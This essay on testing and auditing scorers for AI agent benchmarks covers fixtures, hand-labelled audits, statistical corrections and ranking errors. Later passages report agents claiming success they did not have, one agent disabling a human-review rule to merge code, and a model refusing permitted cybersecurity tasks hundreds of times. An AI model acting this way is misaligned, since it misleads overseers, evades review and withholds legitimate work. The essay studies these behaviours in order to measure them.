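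Most of the models in this study were small, and they wrote each suite in one attempt without reasoning first. On 80 of the problems, Claude Opus 4.8's suites accepted 79% of correct programs when it reasoned first, up from 49%, but reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1. Newer models may do better, but running the reference solution takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

Different solutions can also expose faults in the test environment. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes scorers for programming tasks that run offline with only the software packages the reference solution needs. A correct fix that needs another version of a package may fail to build, and the scorer then marks it wrong. Testing with the reference solution can't reveal this fault because the packages it needs are always there.

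### Runs that do no work

Developers should test an empty submission on every task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports this check for 580 programming tasks. The reference solution passed on every task, but an empty submission also passed on one, which the researchers removed. A random sample of 50 tasks would have had only a 9% chance of including that task.

In the refund benchmark, the empty run passes the toaster task because the right outcome is no refund. The developers can fix this by also requiring an eligibility check and a reply that gives the right amount. They then need a fixture to test the new rule, in which the reply lists every candidate amount, such as "your refund is $0, $34 or $40". A scorer that only searches for the right figure would accept this reply on both tasks.

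Another useful fixture is an agent that gives the same answer to every task. In two early task generators for *DetourBench* (2026), where agents search linked records before making a decision, the same kind of answer was always correct. A scorer that checked only the answer would have passed an agent that had learned to always give that answer.

An and colleagues ran a more elaborate test of this kind on an LLM judge that scores how well an agent gathered its evidence. They wrote 50 trajectories that confidently gave the right answer with plausible but generic reasoning and included no tool calls or observations. The judge gave these an average score of 0.096 out of 1, compared with 0.758 for real runs on the same questions. The two groups' scores didn't overlap, so the AUC was 1.

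That test was easy because the real runs came from an agent that gathers evidence with tools, so a program that only counted tool calls would probably have separated the groups just as well. In a harder test, An and colleagues took real runs and deleted everything that supported one required piece of evidence. The judge lowered its rating for exactly that piece in 73% of cases. The best evidence for the judge comes from 100 unaltered trajectories, on which its scores correlated at 0.77 with ratings by two of the researchers.

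### Near misses on each side of every rule

For each rule, the developers write a trajectory that only just satisfies it and others that only just break it. Here are some for the refund scorer as it stands:

| Fixture | Correct verdict | Scorer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check the kettle, answer a question about a parcel, pay $34 | pass | pass |
| Pay $34, then check the kettle | fail | fail |
| Check the toaster, pay $34 for the kettle | fail | fail |
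| Check the kettle but get no result because the tool times out, pay $34 | fail | **pass** |
| Check the kettle, pay $34.01 | fail | fail |
| Check the kettle, pay $34, then refund $10 on a stranger's order | fail | **pass** |

The developers can prevent the scorer's two false acceptances by making the first rule require a result of "eligible" and having the second rule check all orders for refunds.

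*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge et al., 2026) uses near misses to score code that agents write for video games. In one task, a character must climb steps up to a set height but nothing taller. The agent can see an example with a single step, which the character approaches from one side. In a scored test, the character approaches from the opposite side and then meets a wall above the height limit. Code fails if it works in only one direction or lets the character climb everything.

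### Changes that should and shouldn't alter the verdict

An author can get many more tests from the same fixtures by editing them. Let *S*(*t*) be the scorer's verdict on a trajectory *t*. A harmless change *h* should leave every verdict alone, and a harmful change *d* should turn a correct run into a failure:

- *S*(*h*(*t*)) = *S*(*t*) for every fixture *t*
- *S*(*t*) = pass and *S*(*d*(*t*)) = fail for every correct fixture *t*

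Software testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses metamorphic relations to compare pairs of agent runs, but they work equally well for testing a scorer.

In the kettle task, harmless changes include repeating the look-up, rewording the reply and filling in the refund's "reason" field differently. Harmful ones include moving the payment before the check or checking a different order. Developers should also try the harmless changes on faulty fixtures, since a $40 refund should still fail when the reply is more polite. Making five harmless changes to each of 12 fixtures gives 60 more tests, for which the developers already know the correct verdicts. Repeating a call, for example, would have shown that Mohammadi's order rule rejects correct runs.

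*DetourBench* applies the same idea to the reasoning behind four of its 25 tasks. In a customs duty task, the correct rate is 5.3%. Moving the import date from April to June 1993 changes it to 20%, while replacing 12 irrelevant records leaves it at 5.3%. This confirms that the rate depends on the date and not on those records, but it tests the task's answer rather than the scorer.

An edit may change more than its writer intended, or it may change nothing that the scorer reads. In two early collections from *DetourBench*, 142 pairs of task versions should have differed in only one respect, but every pair differed in others too. In *Auditing the Audit*, one type of formatting change never reached the scorer on two benchmarks because the software stored the change in a field that the scorer's code didn't read. Developers can catch both problems by comparing what the scorer reads before and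 after each edit.

### Faults made by replaying the calls

If the developers made the wrong-amount fixture by editing the correct run's log to change the payment from $34 to $40, the payment tool's receipt and the database would still show $34. Mohammadi's fault injection avoids this mismatch because it replays the altered calls. When an altered run looks up an invented product, the look-up actually fails, and the log records the tool's own response.

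Replaying the calls doesn't guarantee that the run has only one fault. When Mohammadi removed the eligibility check, the altered run refunded the full price of the item. This was also the wrong amount in cases with a restocking fee, so a scorer that looked only at the amount could catch those runs. The refund developers should keep the payment at $34 in their skipped-check fixture so that the missing check is its only fault.

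Developers should also check the final reply, because it may no longer match the payment. For the $40 refund, they can write one version in which the agent tells the customer the refund is $40 and another in which it wrongly says $34. If a judge catches only the second, it may be relying on the mismatch between the reply and the payment. Developers should also report the judge's paired discrimination for each kind of fault.

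Planted faults can also share an accidental clue. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asks agents to write test suites. In a manual check, the researchers found that a single test could catch every planted fault in a program because each fault had changed the location printed in an error message. They hid the location and removed the test.

There is some direct evidence that testing a scorer on programs with planted faults improves its verdicts on model runs. In *GameLogicBench*, each scorer must accept a correct program and another that behaves the same but is written differently. It must reject a naive program and several others that each lack one required ability. When Che and colleagues built versions of the scorers without testing them on the faulty programs, some incorrect submissions by agents passed. An AI agent had written both the scorers and the test programs, so blind spots could remain,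 but a separate agent and three people reviewed the results. The process was demanding, and only 72 of about 200 task ideas made it into the benchmark.

### Logs from earlier systems

If the shop already has a chatbot or human staff handling refunds, their logs will contain situations the developers wouldn't think to write. Finding and labelling the right cases is difficult.

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built test cases from 252,557 sessions with two agents in real use. A developer describes a bad behaviour, such as claiming that tests passed without running them, and the system searches the logs for examples. It cuts each log just before the mistake and asks another model to take the next turn. Two people reviewed 100 of the resulting cases and both confirmed the behaviour in 84, so about one label in six was doubtful.

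The search can also select the wrong cases. One search was meant to find agents that used a software package without listing it in the project's requirements. At first it matched only sessions in which the agent added the package to the list later, so it missed agents that never added it. Correcting this raised the number of matching sessions from 3 to 32.

A panel of three LLM judges scored the models' next turns, and its verdicts matched people's 81.0% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people passed only 16.7% of the responses. A scorer that failed everything would have matched them 83.3% of the time. The published rates imply these counts for 84 responses, each compared with two people's verdicts:

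| | Person passed it | Person failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Panel passed it | 17 | 21 |
| Panel failed it | 11 | 119 |

Judged by the people's labels, more than half of the panel's passes were false acceptances. But the two people agreed with each other only 81.0% of the time, and their kappa was 0.31, lower than the panel's 0.40 with them. With labels this uncertain, it is hard to say how good the panel is. Logs are a good source of realistic situations, but the refund developers would still need to use the shop's policy to decide each correct verdict. They may also be unable to publish the fixtures, just as Min and colleagues were unable to publish their logs.

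### Pilot runs

Authors who run a model a few times before the baseline will probably find faults that their fixtures missed. *DetourBench*'s pilots exposed unclear prompts, shortcut answers and defects in the scorer. Checks during development also found that the scorer compared citations character by character, which had caused 38 false rejections of equivalently formatted citations in 61 runs that the developers inspected. A fixture with a correct citation in an equivalent format would have revealed the same fault without a model.

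After a pilot, the benchmark is no longer an untouched test set, as *DetourBench* acknowledges. Its developers revised tasks after seeing how models behaved. They also selected most of the final tasks because the models differed in how often they succeeded or how many steps they took. Scores on these tasks therefore can't show how often models would differ on ordinary ones.

The refund developers could reduce this problem by running the pilot on tasks they then leave out of the benchmark, with a model they don't plan to rank. They should also rerun every fixture after each repair. *Auditing the Audit* describes seven faults in its own software, one of which the researchers introduced while fixing another.

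### What a paper can claim before the baseline

*Auditing the Audit* requires validation against a reference or human labels to remove its "scorer-unvalidated" label, which three of its ten combinations of model and benchmark received. Two of the three used a scorer for toxic language that the researchers had tested on 100 items. The label remained because that test checked only whether the scorer could find the words it needed to read, and didn't show whether its verdicts were right.

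Hand-written fixtures can't stand in for model runs, even though their known correct verdicts arguably make them a reference. It is therefore safer to keep the label until someone has compared the scorer with human labels on model runs.

The refund developers could still report how many fixtures of each kind they used, who wrote them, and which ones the scorer got wrong at first. They could also claim that the repaired scorer accepts their colleagues' solutions and rejects the listed faults. But they couldn't claim that it is 95% or 100% accurate on agent trajectories, or that a success rate it reports is correct.

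*Auditing the Audit* also recommends publishing a log of every fault found in the scoring software. Each entry records how the researchers found the fault, how it affected the reported numbers, whether an earlier repair had caused it, and how they fixed it. For the refund scorer, one entry would record that a near-miss fixture passed after its eligibility check timed out, and that the rule now requires a result of "eligible". If the final set had 40 fixtures, a paper using the scorer could report: "Scorer-unvalidated. Correct on all 40 fixtures after two repairs; not yet compared with human labels on model runs."

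## How can transfer be measured once model runs exist?

The refund benchmark's developers now run several models on the tasks as a baseline, and the repaired scorer passes 400 of the 1,000 runs. The scorer was right about all 40 fixtures, but its accuracy on these runs is unknown. To estimate it, the developers label a sample of the runs by hand and compare their labels with the scorer's verdicts. Labeling all 1,000 would make the scorer unnecessary.

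### The audit step by step

1. Freeze the scorer. The developers save the exact code, and for an LLM judge also the prompt, the model version and the software that runs it.
2. Draw one random sample from the runs that passed and another from the runs that failed, each spread over all the models and tasks.
3. Have people label the sampled runs by the shop's written policy, without seeing the scorer's verdicts. Two people should label some of the same runs, so that the developers can report how often they agree.
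4. Let the labellers answer "broken task" or "unclear" as well as "correct" or "faulty".
5. Estimate both error rates and publish them, with intervals, next to the fixture result.
6. Repair the scorer, then go through steps 1 to 5 again on fresh runs.

Dong and colleagues audited failed runs on five computer-use benchmarks. They fixed a random seed, shuffled the runs within each group, and took runs from the groups in turn until they had enough, so they couldn't hand-pick interesting cases. They used eight runs only to practise with the labelling instructions and excluded them from the results. Because they sampled only failures, their audit couldn't find any false acceptances.

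An audit that covers only failed runs can miss every defect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, so an audit of failures would have had no conversations to review. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in those conversations. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the scores of the LLM judge that read the same conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and none of those notes changed the gate's verdict. Developers should therefore audit the verdict they publish as well as the judge.

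Blind labelling matters because people tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) lists this bias as a weakness of its own audit, where the form showed labellers the judge's verdict.

The two extra labels, which Dong and colleagues also used, stop people from guessing. "Unclear" means the recorded evidence isn't enough to decide. The developers should report broken tasks separately from scorer errors, and calculate the results twice, once counting all unclear runs as correct and once counting them all as faulty.

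### From 200 labels to a success rate

Suppose the developers label 100 passes and 100 failures, and every label is either "correct" or "faulty". Eight of the passes turn out to be faulty runs, and 15 of the failures turn out to be correct. So 92% of the sampled passes and 15% of the sampled failures were really successes. Passes make up 40% of all runs and failures 60%, which gives an estimated true success rate of:

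0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.368 + 0.090 = 45.8%

The scorer reported a pass rate of 40%. It wrongly accepted about 32 runs and wrongly rejected about 90, so it passed about 58 too few, which made the reported rate 5.8 points too low.

For the margin of error, each sampled percentage *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/100, multiplied by the square of its group's share:

standard error = √(0.4² × 0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.6² × 0.15 × 0.85/100) ≈ 0.024

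The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4.7 points, so the true rate is probably between 41% and 51%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the sampled failures. Labeling more failures and fewer passes would reduce the margin, but only to 4.5 points at the best split of 67 passes and 133 failures.

The 4.7-point margin covers only the uncertainty from labelling a sample. To predict how the same models would do on new runs, the developers must also allow for chance in the 400 passes, which widens the margin to about 5.3 points. Labelling 200 runs at random without using the scorer would have given a margin of 6.9 points, so the scorer's verdicts are still useful despite their errors.

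All of these margins assume that the runs are independent. If each model attempted each task ten times, one bad rule on one task could account for most of the 15 false rejections. The usual solution is a cluster bootstrap, which means drawing whole tasks at random with replacement, redoing the calculation, repeating both steps thousands of times, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method on comparisons between reviews of 82 scientific papers, and redraws whole papers because comparisons from the same paper tend to be similar.

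The sample also gives the two error rates, but they aren't the 8% and 15% found by the labellers. Those are the shares of passes and of failures that were wrong. To get the share of correct runs that the scorer rejects, the developers first have to scale the sample up to all 1,000 runs:

| | Correct runs | Faulty runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer passed | 368 | 32 | 400 |
| Scorer failed | 90 | 510 | 600 |
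| Total | 458 | 542 | 1,000 |

They can now set the result beside the fixture test, assuming that half of the 40 fixtures contained correct work:

| | Fixtures | Model runs (estimate) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work rejected | 0 of 20 | 90 ÷ 458 = 19.7% | 13% to 28% |
| Faulty work accepted | 0 of 20 | 32 ÷ 542 = 5.9% | 3% to 11% |

This comparison measures transfer directly. The fixture result carried over fairly well for faulty work and badly for correct work.

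A few unclear labels can shift the estimate by as much as the margin of error. If four more of the sampled failures had been unclear and all four were actually correct, the estimate would rise by 0.6 × 4%, or 2.4 points, to 48.2%.

Suppose that most of the false rejections involved replies that gave the refund as "34.00 USD". The developers correct the rule, and the scorer then gets all 200 labelled runs right. This result is no longer evidence about new runs, because the developers used the labelled runs to write the repair. Those runs have become fixtures, though more realistic ones than the first 40. The old 8% and 15% don't apply to the repaired scorer either, because it passes a different set of runs. The developers need a new audit on runs that nobody used for the repair. The safest way to get them is to set aside all the runs on some of the tasks before the first audit, because a repair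 made for one task will probably also work on other runs of that task.

### Two statistical corrections

The calculation above works because the labelled runs came from the runs being scored. Developers often want to correct a new success rate with labels from another source, such as an earlier model's runs or a set of fixtures. Whether this works depends on what the labelled examples and the new runs have in common.

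The older of the two standard methods is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true success rate, *r* the share of correct runs that the scorer rejects, and *a* the share of faulty runs that it accepts. The scorer's pass rate *p* is then:

*p* = (1 − *r*)θ + *a*(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *r* − *a*)

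With the refund audit's error rates, this is (0.400 − 0.059) ÷ (1 − 0.197 − 0.059), which is 45.8% again.

The method assumes that *r* and *a* are the same in the labelled set as in the runs being scored, but it allows the share of correct runs to differ. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge scoring responses, half of them correct, and varied the share of correct responses in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed accurate throughout, while the other corrections they tested became biased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that the estimate has the same advantage over the paper's own method, which was off by as much as 14 points.

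Fixtures differ from model runs in what correct and faulty work looks like, as well as in the share of correct work, which fixture authors choose arbitrarily. The first difference changes *r* and *a* themselves, because each is an average over different kinds of run. For example, Mohammadi's order rule rejected none of the scripted correct trajectories but at least a third of the agent's correct runs. Adjusting for the share of correct work can't correct this, so fixtures are not suitable for measuring *r* and *a* on model runs.

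Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. It starts with the scorer's pass rate on all the runs and adds the average difference between label and verdict in the labelled sample:

θ = pass rate + average of (label − verdict)

A correct run or a pass counts as 1, and a faulty run or a fail counts as 0, so a false rejection contributes +1 to the average and a false acceptance contributes −1. In the refund audit, weighting the two samples by the size of their groups gives an average of 0.6 × 15% − 0.4 × 8% = 5.8 points. Adding this to the 40% pass rate gives 45.8%. The calculation in the previous section was therefore a simple form of this method.

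The method assumes that the average difference is the same in both sets. The easiest way to ensure this is to draw the labelled runs at random from the runs being scored. PPI++, a refined version, gives the scorer's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, so a poor scorer does little harm. The method can perform badly with very few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for such corrections, sets a minimum of 15 labels.

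To see what goes wrong with fixtures, suppose the refund scorer had made one error on the 20 correct fixtures and one on the 20 faulty ones. Both error rates would be 5%, and the two errors would cancel out in the average difference:

| Correction | What must be the same in both sets | Estimate with audit labels | Estimate with fixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | Both error rates | 45.8% | 38.9% |
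| Prediction-powered inference | Average of (label − verdict) | 45.8% | 40.0% |

With error rates measured on the fixtures, the Rogan-Gladen correction moves the result in the wrong direction, from 40% to 38.9%. With the perfect score the scorer actually got, neither method would change the 40%, and a claim to have corrected for scorer error would be true but misleading.

Even with suitable labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction is unreliable for a weak scorer. It divides by Youden's *J*, 1 − *r* − *a*, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that can't tell correct runs from faulty ones. As *J* approaches 0, small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected percentages were negative. The correction also fails for a scorer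 that passes everything. With *p* = 1, the formula gives a success rate of at least 100% for any *r* and *a* that leave *J* above zero, so it couldn't have corrected the coffee-ordering agent's gate.

Human labels alone sometimes give a better estimate than a judge's corrected results. Lee and colleagues examined seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None was accurate enough for its corrected results to be more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

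### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

Many readers of a benchmark care more about which agent is better than about the exact success rate. If the scorer has the same two error rates for both agents, the reported gap between them is the true gap multiplied by *J*. This makes the gap smaller, but the better agent still scores higher, apart from chance. If the error rates differ between agents, the order can change.

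Suppose agent A often solves refund tasks by unusual but correct routes, and agent B usually follows the reference solution. The scorer rejects 20% of A's correct runs and only 5% of B's:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50.0% | 46.0% |
| Correct runs rejected | 20% | 5% |
| Faulty runs accepted | 4% | 4% |
| Reported success rate | 42.0% | 45.9% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 45.7% | 50.3% |
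| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 50.0% | 46.0% |

A is 4 points better but appears 3.9 points worse. If the developers combine both agents' runs and use the resulting false-rejection rate of 12.8% to correct both success rates, B's false lead grows to 4.6 points (fifth row). To restore the right order, they must use separate error rates for each agent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which two LLM judges marked answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. The benchmark has known answers, which showed that Gemma was truly 4.8 points better.

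| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt it. Both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, for which *J* was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. Separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave intervals more than 90 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or the difference is large.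 The judges marked exam answers rather than agent runs, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

A good overall score can hide differences in error rates between kinds of prompt. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied whether pressure from a user makes models assert facts about things that don't exist, such as an invented film. The automatic scorer used to flag unsupported claims had an F1 of 0.916 over 288 responses to six kinds of prompt. But it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the sound responses to one kind of prompt and 33.3% of those to another. There were only 48 responses to each kind of prompt, so these differences could be due to chance.

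In a larger and more convincing comparison, Crayton used 300 matched pairs of responses, one to a neutral prompt and one to a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher with the second prompt according to the automatic scorer, but only 2.3 points higher according to the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. The reference labels came from another language model and may also contain errors, but a published result would have depended on which scorer the researchers used.

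The balance between false acceptances and false rejections also matters for agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 judges, built from six judging methods and five language models, on 931 human-labelled runs by agents operating Android phones. Two judges were each right about 80% of the time. One made roughly equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections, and its estimates of agents' success rates were off by 8.6 percentage points on average. The other made almost only false acceptances, and its estimates were off by 17.3 points. Changing the judge moved entries by up to 13 places in a ranking of 24, where each entry was one model's results on one benchmark.

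### Cheaper labelling

Long agent runs are slow to read, so a common approach is to have two LLM judges label every run and have people label only those on which the judges disagree. In Dong and colleagues' version, two judges from different companies labelled all 150 runs. People then labelled the 74 on which the judges disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The other 46 kept the judges' shared label. The saving was small partly because the judges also had to name the type of failure, and any difference there counted as a disagreement.

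This method misses a mistake that both judges make, because no person then sees the run. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of how often judges make the same mistake. They looked for runs on which at least four of five judging methods were wrong, first with GPT-5-mini as the judge and then with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Runs that most methods misjudged | False acceptances | False rejections | Total |
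|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-5-mini | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| With Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71 | 7 | 78 |
| With both | 17 | 5 | 22 |

GPT-5-mini was too strict on these runs and Qwen was too lenient, yet they shared 22 errors. If their errors had been independent, about 4 would have overlapped (48 × 78 ÷ 931). Nearly all of GPT-5-mini's false acceptances were also Qwen's, so checking with Qwen would have caught almost none of them.

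Wang and colleagues suggest that the 22 runs are ambiguous. They may be right, since pairs of their human annotators agreed on only 88.4% of labels before discussing their differences. But a benchmark most needs a person to decide what counts as success when runs are ambiguous.

The developers can still label far fewer runs if they include a random sample of the agreements. Suppose two judges disagree on 150 of the 1,000 refund runs. People label all 150, plus 100 of the other 850, which takes 250 labels instead of 1,000. If 4 of those 100 shared verdicts are wrong, the 850 probably contain about 34 shared errors. If none are wrong, there could still be about 25, since a sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of 3%. The developers then weight the two groups by size, as they did with passes and failures.

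### What reading the transcripts adds

A success rate can mislead even when the scorer is right about every run. The UK AI Security Institute found an example when it reviewed 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must find and submit a hidden string, called a flag. The scorer only compares the submission with the flag, which leaves little room for error.

The reviewers first read failed runs from ten of the tasks and noticed that some models refused to take part. They then counted the messages and tool calls in all the runs. About 30% of one model's runs were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those runs were some form of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model typically submitted the refusal as if it were a flag, and it called the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

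The scorer was right to fail these runs, since none contained the flag. But the runs provide almost no evidence about whether the model could have solved the tasks, and the Institute concluded that the fault undermined its claims about that model's ability. A labeller limited to "correct" and "faulty" would have marked every one of these verdicts correct, so a benchmark that measures ability would benefit from a "refused" label as well.

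The reviewers also used GPT-4.1 to search individual messages for specific statements, such as a claim that the task was impossible. Searching 90 failed runs cost about £30 per statement. The Institute acknowledges that the reviewers had no sampling rule for the runs they read, so they can't estimate how common a problem is from the reading alone, and that they only spot-checked GPT-4.1's results. It recommends combining several methods and publishing the results of such checks alongside the success rates.

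Real runs can also help improve a judge's instructions before anyone relies on its scores. In 2026, researchers searched 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their own work. They used a language model to turn a short description of each behaviour into detailed scoring instructions, then ran the judge on 100 randomly chosen sessions. They read cases it flagged as severe, compared its verdicts with a small set of hand labels, and rewrote the instructions. After several rounds, they had a second model argue against each severe verdict and reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed.

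The resulting judge's instructions reflect what agents actually do, including cases that few people would invent when writing examples by hand. One agent switched off a rule requiring human review, merged its code, and switched the rule back on. But the researchers mostly checked flagged cases, so their checks were better at removing false alarms than at finding misconduct the judge had missed. Focusing on false alarms was reasonable because the judge found severe cases of weakened checks in only 1.9% of the sessions in a public dataset. If it had wrongly flagged even 1% of clean sessions, about half of those findings would have been false.

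Measuring the final judge's accuracy requires a fresh sample, because the 100 sessions were already used to revise the instructions. The sample should include sessions the judge didn't flag. It should also cover many users, because almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from a single user's sessions.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit applies to one scorer and one population of runs. Crayton lists changes that call for a new validation, including changes to the prompts, judge, mix of models, labelling rules and sampling method. For an agent benchmark, the most common of these changes is a new model. Jang and colleagues' judge, for instance, agreed with people less often on runs from two new models.

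A new scaffold can matter just as much. Suppose the refund agents could make only one tool call at a time during the baseline, and the new scaffold allows several at once. An agent can now send the payment along with the eligibility check, before it knows the result. No run in the first audit could have done this, so the audit's error rates don't cover it. A better scaffold may also raise the success rate, which would make the scorer's fail verdicts less reliable.

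A small sample of labeled runs from the new model can't justify keeping the old error rates, even if it shows no clear difference from them. By Crayton's calculation, detecting a 10-point difference between error rates of around 20% to 30% takes 292 correct runs from each model. It is better to use the new labels to correct the new model's success rate directly and accept a wider margin. With 50 passes and 50 failures instead of 100 of each, the margin in the refund example would grow from 4.7 points to 6.7.

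Developers who train a model against the scorer need to audit the scorer repeatedly during training. Most of the runs they label should be ones the scorer passed, because training makes wrongly passed runs more common.
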